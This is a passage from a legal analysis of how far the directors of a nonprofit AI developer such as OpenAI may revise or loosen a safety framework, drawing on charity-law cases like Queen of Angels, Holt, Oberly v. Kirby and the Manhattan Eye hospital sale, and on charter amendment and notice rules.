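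If the framework and the frontier models are both means, the directors can't settle a conflict between them by calling one of them the purpose. They have to explain why, in this case, weakening a safeguard serves humanity better than slowing down. They may have a good explanation, but "we would fall behind" is incomplete on its own.

### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

California courts have twice considered charities that kept their good intentions but changed what they did. One case was *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1977. It involved a nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 the corporation's board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The rent was at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. The corporation planned to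 spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

The attorney general objected that the corporation held its assets in trust primarily to run a hospital. The corporation replied that its articles listed several purposes, including medical treatment "of every kind and character" and acts of Christian charity among the sick, and that free clinics served both. On this argument, the purpose was care for the sick, and a clinic was a better means of providing it.

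The court accepted that clinics might be just as worthy but ruled against the corporation. The corporation's name included the word "Hospital", and its articles mentioned a hospital repeatedly but never mentioned clinics. The court thought this was enough without further evidence. It added that the corporation had operated a hospital for 44 years, had raised money from the public for one, and had told the tax authorities that it was in the "business of running a hospital". The court said the corporation could keep the hospital and its assets, or give up the hospital and lose the assets to the successors named in its articles, "but it cannot do both".

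The same judgment accepted changes of means as long as the hospital continued. The court said that the corporation "certainly can and has" used some of its assets and income for purposes other than running a hospital. The corporation had housed a clinic since 1932, and nobody suggested that this was improper. But the court made this point in passing, while ruling against the charity on the lease, so it supports a developer less than a judgment upholding a disputed change would.

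In *Queen of Angels*, the hospital's directors wanted to give up the work for which the charity existed, collect income from a commercial operator, and spend it on other good works. The OpenAI Foundation would be doing something similar if it approved weaker safeguards because faster sales would pay for more medical research grants. The court's reasoning suggests that the value of those grants would be no defence.

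### A college that gave up osteopathy

The hospital case relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Osteopathic medicine emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand more than mainstream, or allopathic, medicine does. The college had trained osteopaths since 1914 and had raised money for that work. In 1961 a majority of its trustees voted to remove the word "osteopathic" from its name and to seek accreditation as an allopathic medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23.

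The college's articles committed it to running an osteopathic college, but one that taught "all branches of learning" relevant to health, including any that might become relevant in future. The majority relied on those words and also argued that the differences between the two schools of medicine were insignificant, so the same teaching would continue under another name.

The trial court had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a threatened breach of a charitable trust. Teaching allopathic medicine was proper, but only as far as it was useful in training osteopaths. The college was therefore free to add courses, but it could still depart from its purpose by changing the emphasis of its teaching as a whole. Whether it had done so was a question of fact for trial. The court never found that the college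 had abandoned osteopathy, so people who cite *Holt* for that overstate the decision.

*Holt* helps a critic because the trustees had changed the college's name but not the purpose clause. It directly supports the idea that a charity can change its end while keeping the same stated purpose. It also suggests how a court might approach a framework that a developer has loosened bit by bit. No single revision would have to be decisive, and the court would want evidence about the work as a whole.

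Both decisions come from California, and OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general supervises it because it holds charitable assets in the state, but the agreement he signed describes the directors' duties as duties under Delaware law. A Delaware judge could find these cases persuasive but would not have to follow them.

### How much depends on the wording

The purpose clauses of the hospital and the college both named an activity. Whether an activity is a means or part of the purpose depends on how specifically the clause is worded. If the hospital's articles had read "to care for the sick of Los Angeles", the clinics would have been one way of doing that, and the case would probably have gone the other way. If the college's purpose had been simply to train doctors, the trustees could have dropped osteopathy as an outdated method.

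OpenAI's mission is as general as these imaginary clauses, and it doesn't mention testing, thresholds or stopping. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use *Queen of Angels* against a revised framework, because they would be asking a court to treat the framework like the hospital, even though only the hospital was in the articles.

The clause is also broad enough to allow a defence that failed in *Holt*. The attorney general had decided not to act against the college because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest". The Supreme Court of California called this test "clearly incorrect", because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose and not merely for the public good. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit everyone, which is nearly the same as the public good. Evidence that a looser framework would do more good than harm is therefore relevant to OpenAI in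 a way that it wasn't to a college of osteopathy. The defence would still have to concern how AGI turns out, rather than good works in general.

But a vague clause doesn't give directors complete freedom. The hospital's articles were clear enough without its tax statements. OpenAI's clause is much less clear about safety, so a court would probably look harder at the registration, the contracts, the OpenAI Charter and the frameworks.

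A developer that wanted to make a safeguard permanent could write it into the certificate. A clause such as "to develop AI only where independent tests show that it will not cause mass casualties" would turn testing from a policy into part of the purpose. It would also be impractical, since the tests might become obsolete within a year. Directors therefore have a legitimate reason to keep such details out of a purpose clause, so their absence isn't a sign of bad faith.

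### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filing

The most widely reported change to OpenAI's stated mission appeared in a tax return, not in a certificate or a framework. Most American charities file this return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year, and the IRS makes it public. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's latest form no longer described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The mission was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

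Simon Willison compared OpenAI's forms year by year on his blog and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission statement in the form for 2022, kept it for 2023, and deleted almost the whole statement for 2024. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, was therefore wrong to write that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)* does not contain the word, though it does express a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology". The larger point still holds, because the 2024 statement does not mention safety at all.

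Ebrahim reads the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The same edit also deleted the old statement's description of OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is at least as relevant to that claim. According to Gioino, OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

Legally, the statement is the charity's answer to a tax form prompt to "briefly describe the organization's mission", and changing it doesn't amend the purpose clause in the certificate. The timing also makes the change poor evidence of a new purpose. OpenAI filed the form in late 2025, and the new sentence matches wording that Not for Private Gain had quoted from the certificate that April, so the change brought the form closer to the existing purpose clause. That same autumn, OpenAI signed an agreement with two attorneys general that the mission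 alone would govern its safety decisions, which a charity quietly giving up on safety would have been unlikely to do.

The filings still have some value as evidence. In *Queen of Angels*, the California Court of Appeal held that the hospital's statements to the tax authorities and its appeals for money helped to "bind" it to its purpose. By the same logic, the forms in which OpenAI described its work as building safe AI are evidence of what it undertook to do, and they remain evidence after a later edit. Donors may also have relied on such descriptions. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and under *Holt* a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them.

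The word's omission is therefore less useful to a critic than the years when it, or something like it, was included. The omission could support an inference about the directors' priorities if other evidence pointed the same way, such as minutes in which they discussed removing the word because it got in the way of a release. By itself, it might only show that somebody in the finance department copied a shorter sentence. Gioino also quotes Ebrahim's worry that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. An explicit mention would help, but it would have to be in the certificate.

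### Three invented revisions

Suppose a charity with OpenAI's current mission builds frontier models. Its framework covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and commits the charity to stop training any model that crosses a danger threshold until adequate safeguards are in place.

The directors first remove chemical weapons from the framework, because repeated tests show that the models add almost nothing to what a chemist can find in a library. This is a policy change. The charity still looks for catastrophic dangers and acts on what it finds, and has only revised its view of where they are. It would still be a policy change if the directors were wrong, because their mistake would be about means. The revision would look worse if they made it against their staff's advice, a week before a model was expected to fail the chemical tests. A critic could then use it as evidence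 of what the directors were really pursuing, though one such episode would rarely be enough.

Next, the directors change the promise so that the charity will stop only if no competitor is close to building a similar model. This change is much harder to classify. It may be consistent with the purpose, which concerns the outcome for humanity rather than the charity's own conduct, because stopping may achieve little if competitors carry on. But if competitors are always close behind, the charity will never have to stop, and the directors have in effect repealed the promise while leaving it in the text.

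*Holt* suggests treating this as a question of fact about the charity's work as a whole, including whether it has kept its other safeguards and whether the directors considered humanity's interests or only whether slowing down would lose them customers. With a purpose clause this broad, a court would probably accept the revision as a policy change if the directors could show that they had considered whether slowing down would serve humanity better. If the clause had named stopping as part of the purpose, the same revision would need an amendment.

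In the final case, the directors repeal the whole framework without replacing it and keep training larger models. This comes closest to closing the hospital. As far as anyone can tell, the charity has given up every method it had for learning whether its products might kill large numbers of people, yet it still claims to be ensuring that those products benefit everyone. The argument from necessary means is strongest here, and the breadth of the purpose clause is less of a defence, because the clause would have to be broad enough to cover not checking.

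Even after repealing its framework, the charity might still test every model and hold back the dangerous ones under unwritten rules, which would be careless but might not abandon the purpose. Or it might have stopped building frontier models and have nothing left to test. A plaintiff would have to prove, mainly from the charity's internal records, that it had kept training frontier models but stopped testing them.

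## How far directors may revise a safety policy on their own authority

The answer in each of those invented cases depended partly on what the directors knew and why they acted. Corporate law has a settled way of handling such questions, which begins with a presumption in the directors' favor.

Directors manage a corporation, and judges don't remake their decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that a decision was proper if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the result and acted in good faith. A challenger has to disprove one of these conditions before the court will consider whether the decision was sensible. Risks that go wrong can look careless in hindsight, so without the rule directors would stop taking them.

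Delaware gives charity directors similar protection. It has no separate statute for nonprofit corporations, and Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (2012) explains that the general corporation law applies to them through a "translator provision". In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Walsh (1991) wrote for the Supreme Court of Delaware that a court "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by those who run a charity, just as it cannot for a business.

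California's statute for its own charities generally shields directors from personal liability if they act in good faith and make reasonable inquiries. But a court can still stop a decision even if the directors don't owe damages for it. In *Holt*, the osteopathy case, the Supreme Court of California treated an alleged departure from the college's purpose as a question for trial, not one for the trustees to settle. A coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 disputed whether Delaware law governs OpenAI's directors, and OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point in their reply. The agreement that the attorney general signed that October refers to duties under Delaware law, so the Delaware rule is the place to start.

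By default, directors may change a threshold, replace a test or abolish an internal committee, and a challenger can't win just by showing that the decision was wrong. But the charity must have the power to do what the directors decide. Duane Morris' *New Risks for Hospital Boards* (2006) describes the case of Shorter College in Georgia, whose board transferred the college's assets to a new corporation. Georgia law allowed a dissolving nonprofit to transfer its assets only to an existing corporation in the same general business. The board lost, and following a better procedure would not have changed the result.

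### The Kirby family's foundation

*Oberly v. Kirby*, the source of the "palpable and identifiable threat" test, began as a family dispute over a charitable foundation that Fred M. Kirby set up in 1931. By 1973 his grandson Fred was its only surviving member, which gave him the power to choose directors and new members. The certificate required at least three members, but Fred left the vacancies open until 1984, when he secretly appointed his wife and four children. When his three siblings, who were directors, found out, they tried to replace the new members by amending the bylaws. The members then voted the siblings off the board, and the siblings sued.

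Delaware's attorney general joined the case and added a complaint about a share swap. In 1985 the foundation had exchanged about 1.1 million shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for about 2.1 million shares in American Express. Fred and his siblings had approved the swap as directors of the foundation, and they all owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

The court first had to choose between trust law and corporate law. The attorney general wanted it to apply trust law because that almost always forbids self-dealing by trustees. Walsh chose corporate law, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation makes an outright gift for its corporate purposes and accepts more flexible rules. He relied on *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, an earlier Delaware case that challenged one foundation's grant of 55% of its assets to another.

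The court gave charity directors the same freedom as business directors, but then limited it. Because a charity is set up for a particular purpose, its directors and members owe a "special duty" to pursue that purpose and protect the charity's property. Any act that endangers the purpose or the property is ultra vires, though a threat to the purpose must be "palpable and identifiable".

The Supreme Court couldn't tell whether the trial judge had used this standard, so it applied the standard to the facts itself. For a safety framework, this means that directors' sincere belief that there is no threat doesn't settle whether there is one. Fred won. He had been deceitful, but under his management the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its annual grants from $200,000 to $8 million. The siblings also warned that he might die and leave the foundation to inexperienced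 relatives, but the court considered this an inadequate basis for finding a threat.

The share swap needed a different analysis because the directors had a conflict of interest. Independent directors could have approved it, but the foundation had none. The directors therefore had to prove that the swap was entirely fair, both in its price and in how they had reached it. The court found that it was, because their lawyer had bargained for over a month and any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. The court didn't require a formal opinion from an investment bank.

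Approval by independent directors can cure a conflict of interest, but it can't give the charity a power that it lacks. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) quotes a footnote from the judgment saying that even a transaction approved by disinterested directors is "not legally binding" if it poses a clear threat to the charitable purpose.

The attorney general lost on every point. Critics of OpenAI often quote the sentence about a palpable threat, and the court did apply it, but nobody in the case had exceeded the limit it sets. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on what would exceed that limit.

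### Whether a looser framework could be such a threat

The court didn't define "palpable" or "identifiable". On a natural reading, the danger has to be real enough to notice and specific enough to name.

Some revisions could meet that description. Suppose a charity's own tests show that a model can break into well-protected computer systems, and the directors delete the rule that protects the model from theft. A critic could name the danger, explain how it would come about and cite the charity's evidence for it. A critic would find it much harder to object to a higher threshold for a model that nobody has built, because the objection would rest mostly on a disputed probability.

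In a hypothetical dispute, the safety staff think that dropping a safeguard raises the chance of a mass-casualty incident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Outside reviewers see no difference in risk. The directors think that keeping the safeguard would delay the model and leave the market to a competitor whose model carries a risk of 1 in 200. A judge would have no good way to decide who is right, and the Kirby court's impatience with speculation about Fred's death would help the directors.

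The analogy with the Kirby foundation is weak in one respect. That foundation existed to give money away, so damage to its purpose would have shown up in its accounts. OpenAI's purpose concerns how a technology turns out, and the worst outcomes could be irreversible, so a court that waited for evidence of harm might act too late. This argument would be stronger if the staff's estimate rested on a test result. If it is only an informed guess, a court would probably leave the decision with the directors.

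The word "any" is also a problem. Read literally, the rule would forbid any action that poses an identifiable threat, even one that averts a greater threat. That would cast doubt on every release of a frontier model. It would also cast doubt on many decisions to hold one back, because OpenAI told California that its ability to ensure beneficial AGI would be "compromised" if it couldn't compete with better-funded businesses. A court can't apply a rule that forbids both choices, so it would have to compare the threats. With a purpose as broad as OpenAI's, the law mostly leaves that comparison to directors.

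The part of the rule about assets doesn't help a critic much either. A disaster caused by a careless release could destroy much of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but a long pause might also reduce it.

Loosening the policy once would therefore probably fail the *Oberly* test only if the charity's own evidence pointed to a specific danger and the directors removed the protection against that danger without adequately replacing it.

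### The duty of obedience

Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to be diligent and informed, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. Some courts and scholars add a duty of obedience for charities, which requires directors to be faithful to the charity's purpose. If it is a separate duty, directors could breach it by departing from that purpose, even if they were careful and honest.

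The best-known statement of the duty comes from a New York trial court, in a case about the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, which had treated patients and trained specialists since 1869. In January 1999 the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center made an unexpected offer for the hospital's buildings, and within weeks the board voted to sell. In May it accepted $41 million from the cancer centre and a property developer. The board planned to close the hospital and spend much of the money on diagnostic and treatment clinics in poorer parts of the city.

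New York law required a court to approve the sale of substantially all of a charity's assets. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999), the hospital had to show that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote its purposes. After a thirteen-day hearing, the court refused to approve the sale.

The plan resembled the one in *Queen of Angels*, where another hospital wanted to run clinics, but the New York judge spent much more time on how the board had reached its decision. He accepted that hospitals like this one were losing inpatients and income, but he held that the duty of obedience requires a board to try first to preserve its mission, and that abandoning it should be a "carefully chosen option of last resort". This board had hardly tried to preserve its mission, and it dismissed offers from two hospital networks after its adviser described them incompletely.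 One network had offered to cover all losses for five years and invest up to $15 million, and the other had offered at least $3 million a year for ten years.

The order of events mattered most to the judge. A board should first decide whether the purpose needs to change and then sell the building if necessary. Here the offer for the building came first, and the new purpose did not appear in the minutes until two months after the board voted to sell. The board commissioned a business plan for the clinics when the state health department asked for one, and it hired the consultants to support the plan rather than test it.

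The case is useful to a critic of a loosened framework because the judge treated reasons given after a decision as evidence against the people who gave them. But it has serious limits as authority. The hospital was giving up its entire historic activity, and the statute required it to justify that in advance. A developer needs no court's permission to revise a framework, so the challenger would normally bear the burden of proof. New York also holds charity directors to a higher standard than business directors, while Delaware starts from its business standards for charity directors too. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Nonprofit Governance* (2020) notes that New York's nonprofit statute requires "care" and "skill", words that its business statute lacked.

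Not everyone accepts that obedience is a separate duty. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors whose summaries of the law are influential but not binding, left it out of an early draft of the project that became its restatement on charitable nonprofits. vLex's *Nonprofit Governance* quotes a comment in that draft saying that the institute's principles did "not employ the terminology of a duty of obedience". A dissenting judge in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State*, a case about the health insurer Empire Blue Cross, did list obedience with care and loyalty as duties of nonprofit directors, but the majority dismissed the claim that he wanted to let proceed.

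The critics have a point, because "obedience" suggests following instructions and a broad purpose clause contains hardly any. A director told to obey the words "benefits all of humanity" still has to decide what to do about a cyberattack threshold. Too strict a reading of the duty could also stop a charity from adapting.

In Delaware, it may not matter much which duty a court names. A director who owes loyalty to a charity owes it to an organisation with a purpose, and the *Oberly* rule limits what the charity can do regardless. The New York case also raises a practical question that would be worth asking under any duty, which is whether the directors tried to keep the mission's protections before they gave them up.

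### Facts that weaken the directors' position

A court defers only to a judgement the directors actually made. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework and the board can reverse them. Directors who never saw a major revision would have trouble claiming that they had weighed it. They could answer that boards are allowed to delegate, that nobody expects them to debate every edit to a testing manual, and that *Oberly* doesn't require a formal expert opinion. That answer is good for a technical change but poor for the deletion of a promise to stop development, which any attentive director would expect to discuss.

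A thin record can also harm directors who did discuss the matter. Twenty doctors spoke at a board meeting of the Manhattan hospital, but the official minutes covered them in a single page that left out what they said. The board's secretary, a corporate lawyer, testified that one keeps minutes "sanitized". The court then obtained 26 pages of staff notes. If a developer's minutes omit its safety team's objections, a judge who later finds those objections elsewhere may trust the rest of the minutes less.

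Conflicts of interest are harder to assess at OpenAI. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect, but both boards must put the mission first on safety, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of a conflict. A director who personally owned shares in the company would have a clearer conflict. In *Oberly*, the court treated the siblings Grace and Ann as interested even though their only role at Alleghany was owning its stock. But that case involved a sale, and a court might not make directors prove the "entire fairness" of a policy revision that merely raised the value of their shares.

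The safest course is to let directors without a stake decide. OpenAI told California that it had a majority-independent board and had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, which is the sort of evidence it would need. The advisers' independence matters too. The Manhattan hospital's adviser was to receive 1% of the value of any deal, and two directors who voted for the sale didn't know that the fee depended on a deal. A risk assessment by staff whose bonuses depend on a launch date would raise the same doubt about independence.

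The most contested revisions will be those with a commercial motive. *Not For Private Gain* argues that competitive advantage may be relevant to OpenAI's decisions but can't be a sufficient reason to give up safeguards, and it cites press reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule. The paper opposed a corporate restructuring, which would have been much harder to reverse than a policy revision. The distinction between a relevant reason and a sufficient one still applies to a revision, and the directors have to explain what humanity would lose by waiting.

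Directors can often give that explanation. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of OpenAI's first GPT model, released two years earlier. They also wrote that donations could never have paid for such growth and that investors had declined to fund the company because of its unusual structure. If a charity needs to be at the frontier to influence the technology, revenue is a means to its purpose, and ignoring it would be irresponsible.

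This argument is convincing in general but much less so as a defence of any particular safety shortcut. A court could ask the directors whether they would have made the same revision if it had brought in no extra money. If so, the commercial benefit is incidental. Otherwise, they need to explain what the money was for and why that use justified the extra risk.

### When small revisions add up

A series of revisions can take a charity further than its directors would have been willing to go in one vote. Suppose each revision lets the charity accept 25% more risk than the version before it, and the directors reasonably call each increase modest. After five revisions the charity accepts about three times the original risk, and after ten, more than nine times. Each decision may deserve a court's deference, but the directors never decided whether to accept the total increase.

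Under *Holt*, a court may look at a charity's work as a whole, and the history of the Manhattan hospital shows where gradual change might become something else. The hospital gave up some of its beds for outpatient surgery in 1993, opened an outpatient centre in Harlem in 1995 and planned another in Brooklyn. The judge criticised none of this, because the main hospital stayed open throughout and the Harlem centre sent it patients. The judge did object to the board's later proposal to close the hospital and keep the clinics. A critic of a safety framework should likewise look for the point at which what remains can no longer do the framework's main job of finding catastrophic dangers and acting on them, and not just count the deletions.

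OpenAI has tightened some rules while loosening others, so its record would be difficult to present as a steady weakening. That pattern could change, and directors can guard against drift by comparing each proposed version of the policy with the original as well as with the last one.

The directors could also reply that a charity that never loosened a rule would serve its purpose badly. Rigid rules can defeat their own purpose. If OpenAI had been unable to drop its 2023 scoring method, for instance, it would have gone on relying on results it believed to be misleading. A compulsory delay can also keep people on an older model with known weaknesses while a safer one is held back. This reply is strong when the directors can name the rule, the harm it was doing and what replaced it. It is weaker when they say only that the field is moving fast.

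### The same revision, decided twice

A hypothetical charity's framework promises that no model above its threshold for biological weapons will go on sale "until outside experts have tested its safeguards". The directors change this to a promise that staff will test the safeguards, "with outside experts where we judge that they would add useful information". The new wording is looser because it makes testing by outside experts optional.

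In the first version of events, the head of safety raises the matter in March, with no launch planned until autumn. She reports that outside testers found two weaknesses in the last four models, both of which staff had already found, and that each round of testing took six weeks. During those weeks the public went on using an older model with weaker safeguards. The directors consult two biosecurity specialists with no ties to the charity. One supports the change, and the other warns that staff will become complacent if nobody checks their work. The directors record his objection and resolve to review the new rule after a year against the original one. A director who owns shares in the charity's business leaves the room for the vote. The papers include the finance director's estimate that faster releases will raise revenue, and the directors explain in the minutes why the change would be worth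 making without that increase.

A challenge to this revision would almost certainly fail. The directors informed themselves, dealt with the conflict and gave reasons connected to the purpose. The old rule was catching nothing that staff had missed, so it is hard to see a palpable threat in relaxing it. If the second specialist is right and staff later miss something serious, the directors will have made a mistake, but the business judgment rule is meant to protect directors who make that kind of mistake.

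In the second version, the charity has announced a launch for 1 June, and the outside testers say they need until the 20th. On 24 May the head of sales warns that a delay will lose a large contract. The chief executive circulates the new wording the next day, and the directors approve it by email. The safety staff have written a memo reporting that the model gave detailed answers to some dangerous questions and that they don't yet know why, but nobody sends it to the directors. The director with shares takes part in the vote. In July, after a journalist asks about the change, the charity hires a consultant to write a justification, and he produces the argument about people being stuck on an older model.

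The argument may even be correct, but it played no part in the decision, and a judge who followed the Manhattan case would give it little weight. The critic could attack the presumption because the directors were badly informed and because one of them had a stake. Unlike most challengers, the critic could also cite a specific danger from the charity's own records, which the staff described in their memo.

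The directors' best defence would be that the revision did no harm. In *Oberly*, the court did not penalise Fred for his secrecy because it hadn't harmed the foundation. If the safeguards later proved sound, a court might likewise leave the new wording alone, or criticise the directors' carelessness without finding that the charity had changed its purpose. One rushed vote shows only that the directors put a contract first once. To prove that the charity now existed to win contracts, a critic would have to show that they did the same at the launches that followed.

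## How a nonprofit changes its purpose: charter amendment, notice and cy pres

Directors can change a charity's purpose by amending the purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation. Lawyers usually call this a charter amendment, which is unrelated to the OpenAI Charter. The directors may also need to go to court, because money the charity collected under the old clause sometimes stays restricted to the old purpose, and donors sometimes attach conditions that directors can't change.

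| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Attorney general's part | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment in Delaware | Directors want a new purpose | Majority of the whole board | None under the amendment statute | New purpose clause |
| Amendment in California | Directors want a new purpose | Directors, and members if the charity has voting members | Gives a ruling if the charity asks for one | New purpose clause |
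| Amendment in New York | The charity wants to add, change or drop a purpose | The charity, then the attorney general or a judge | Approves, or receives notice of the court application | New purpose clause |
| Deviation | Unforeseen circumstances obstruct the purpose | A court | Represents the public | New terms, same purpose |
| Cy pres | The purpose has become impossible, impracticable, unlawful or wasteful | A court | Represents the public | A similar purpose for the same assets |

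### Amending the certificate in Delaware

A Delaware charity can change its purpose under section 242 of the general corporation law, part of the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, which allows a corporation to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. A charity is normally a nonstock corporation, so it has no stockholders to consult. The board passes a resolution that sets out the new wording and declares it advisable. If a majority of all the directors then vote in favour, the charity files a certificate of amendment with the Secretary of State and the new purpose takes effect.

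Section 242 doesn't require the charity to notify the attorney general, before or after the vote. Members vote only if the certificate gives them that right. The legislature revised the section effective 1 August 2026 but did not change the rule for nonstock corporations.

There are also few limits on what an amendment can say. An amended certificate may contain anything that a new corporation could lawfully put in its first one, and under the Delaware Code's *Formation* a corporation may exist for "any lawful business or purposes". The amendment statute alone would therefore allow a charity to change its purpose from AI safety to something unrelated, such as supporting opera.

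A critic could object that the special duty in *Oberly v. Kirby* applies when directors vote on an amendment, as in any other vote. The directors could answer that the legislature expressly gave them the power to change purposes, and that a duty to protect the old purpose in all circumstances would make that power useless. *Oberly* concerned control of a board and a share swap, so it doesn't settle the question.

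OpenAI has amended its purpose clause in this way. Shortly after its partnership with Microsoft began, it filed an amended certificate that replaced its 2015 commitment to open-sourcing with a promise to "seek to distribute" the technology. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general in April, compares the old and new wording. The petitioners accept that there are serious arguments against open-sourcing powerful AI, but they think OpenAI made the change for profit, citing its timing.

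OpenAI had to amend its certificate of incorporation to drop its commitment to open-sourcing, because that commitment was in the purpose clause. It only had to publish a new policy to drop the persuasion thresholds from its safety framework in 2025.

### Amending the certificate in California and New York

California also leaves amendments mostly to the charity, except for those that would turn it into another kind of corporation, such as a business. A charity that is unsure of its position may ask the attorney general to rule on whether he would oppose a proposed amendment as inconsistent with a charitable trust. The California Code of Regulations' *Attorney General Regulations Under Nonprofit Corporation Law* (2013) require the charity to explain its reasons, the benefit it expects and the criteria the directors used, and to hand over the minutes of every meeting at which they discussed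 the change. The attorney general can approve, disapprove or decline to comment, and aims to reply within 60 days.

The request and the reply go into a public file, apart from confidential material. The regulations don't require a board to request a ruling. A cautious board might welcome the chance, since a favourable ruling would make a later challenge less likely, but one with embarrassing minutes would probably prefer not to ask.

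New York is much stricter. Under section 804 of its nonprofit law (New York State Senate, *Approvals, notices and effect*), a charity that wants to add, change or eliminate a purpose must get approval from either the attorney general or a justice of the supreme court, a trial court in New York. A charity can go to the judge even after the attorney general has refused, but it must give the attorney general ten days' written notice. So if OpenAI had been a New York charity, its directors couldn't have dropped open-sourcing from its purpose clause on their votes alone.

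These procedures begin when a charity changes its certificate of incorporation. A developer can weaken every threshold in its safety framework without changing that document, so revising the framework does not by itself trigger them.

### Events that do require notice

Statutes impose stricter requirements when a charity disposes of its property. California Corporations Code section 5913 requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the transaction is part of its regular activities or the attorney general has waived notice. The California Code of Regulations also lists mergers and dissolutions among the events that involve the attorney general. For hospitals and similar facilities, the Corporations Code requires the attorney general's written consent, so the attorney general can stop the transaction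 without first going to court.

Massachusetts has a notice rule that comes closer to covering a change of purpose. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, a public charity must give notice if it decides both to transfer substantially all of its property and to change its activities materially. Gallop, a lawyer writing about the statute, says the notice period is at least 30 days and warns that many charities don't know about the rule. A charity that keeps its property but changes how it uses it has no duty to give notice under this rule.

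Loosening or repealing a safety framework would fall outside all of these rules, because the developer would still own its models, computers and shares. An attorney general may therefore first hear of a Delaware charity's new framework or purpose clause after it has taken effect, unless the charity has agreed to give earlier notice, as OpenAI has for some changes.

### California's reach over a Delaware charity

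OpenAI's charity is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal business. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* accepts that Delaware law therefore covers matters such as adopting bylaws and holding meetings. But it argues that California has the closer connection to the charity's assets, because OpenAI collected them while it was based and operating there.

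The petition's case is strongest on supervision. The definition of a charitable corporation in California's Government Code includes any similar out-of-state corporation "doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes. The attorney general may investigate whether such a corporation is carrying out the purposes in its articles, without waiting for an amendment or sale, and may order people to testify under oath and hand over documents. For someone worried about a weakened framework, this power is more useful than the notice rules because it could be used to obtain the staff memos and minutes that explain the revision.

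It is less clear that the 20-day notice rule applies to OpenAI. Guidance from the California Attorney General describes it as a duty of "any California public benefit corporation", which suggests that it covers only charities formed in California. The Attorney General's more recent regulations refer to the assets of "a Charitable Corporation or Trust", which includes OpenAI if the phrase has the same meaning as in the Government Code.

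The petitioners thought OpenAI should have given this notice in 2019, when it moved its staff and most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI replied that it had announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office, citing a November 2020 filing. A report made after the change can't serve as advance notice, though OpenAI didn't concede that it owed any.

### The hospital that wanted to make grants

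Even after a valid amendment, a charity may be unable to spend money it already holds on the new purpose. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986) concerned a charity that had existed since 1892 to run a homeopathic hospital. It had no building until a trust created by Mary Ida Converse paid for one in 1939 and 1940. In 1984 the charity agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company and planned to continue as a grant-maker. In September 1985 it amended its articles to add two purposes, supporting convalescent homes and taking part in "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

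The attorney general argued that a charity could amend its purposes only to further its "dominant charitable purpose". The court found no such limit in the statute, which allowed two-thirds of the members to change the charity's purposes, so it let the new purposes stand. It told the attorney general to ask the legislature for a limit.

The court also limited how the hospital could spend the proceeds of the sale. The hospital had incorporated the terms of the Converse trust into its bylaws and promised never to amend the bylaws inconsistently with those terms. The trust allowed spending on hospitals and convalescent homes, but not on public health in general. Even people who gave without conditions had given under that promise. So the court held that the directors would breach their duty if they spent money from the trust, or from unrestricted gifts received before the amendment, on the broad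 new purpose. The charity could spend later unrestricted gifts on it, assuming the purpose was otherwise valid.

The decision is narrower than people sometimes suggest, because it depended on what the court called the "unique, intertwined relationship" between the hospital and the trust. The court also said that charities would have "unfettered discretion" if they could redirect all their funds by amendment, and it quoted the attorney general's example of donors to a home for abandoned animals, who don't expect a later board to take up vivisection. The court didn't need these remarks to decide the case.

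The judges also reasoned that, without an amendment, a hospital charity that gave up its only authorised activity would have become "an empty shell" and would have had to ask the court to dissolve it. For an AI charity, quietly abandoning its purpose is therefore riskier in one respect than openly amending it, because an amendment at least gives the corporation something lawful to do next.

### The foundation for printers' employees

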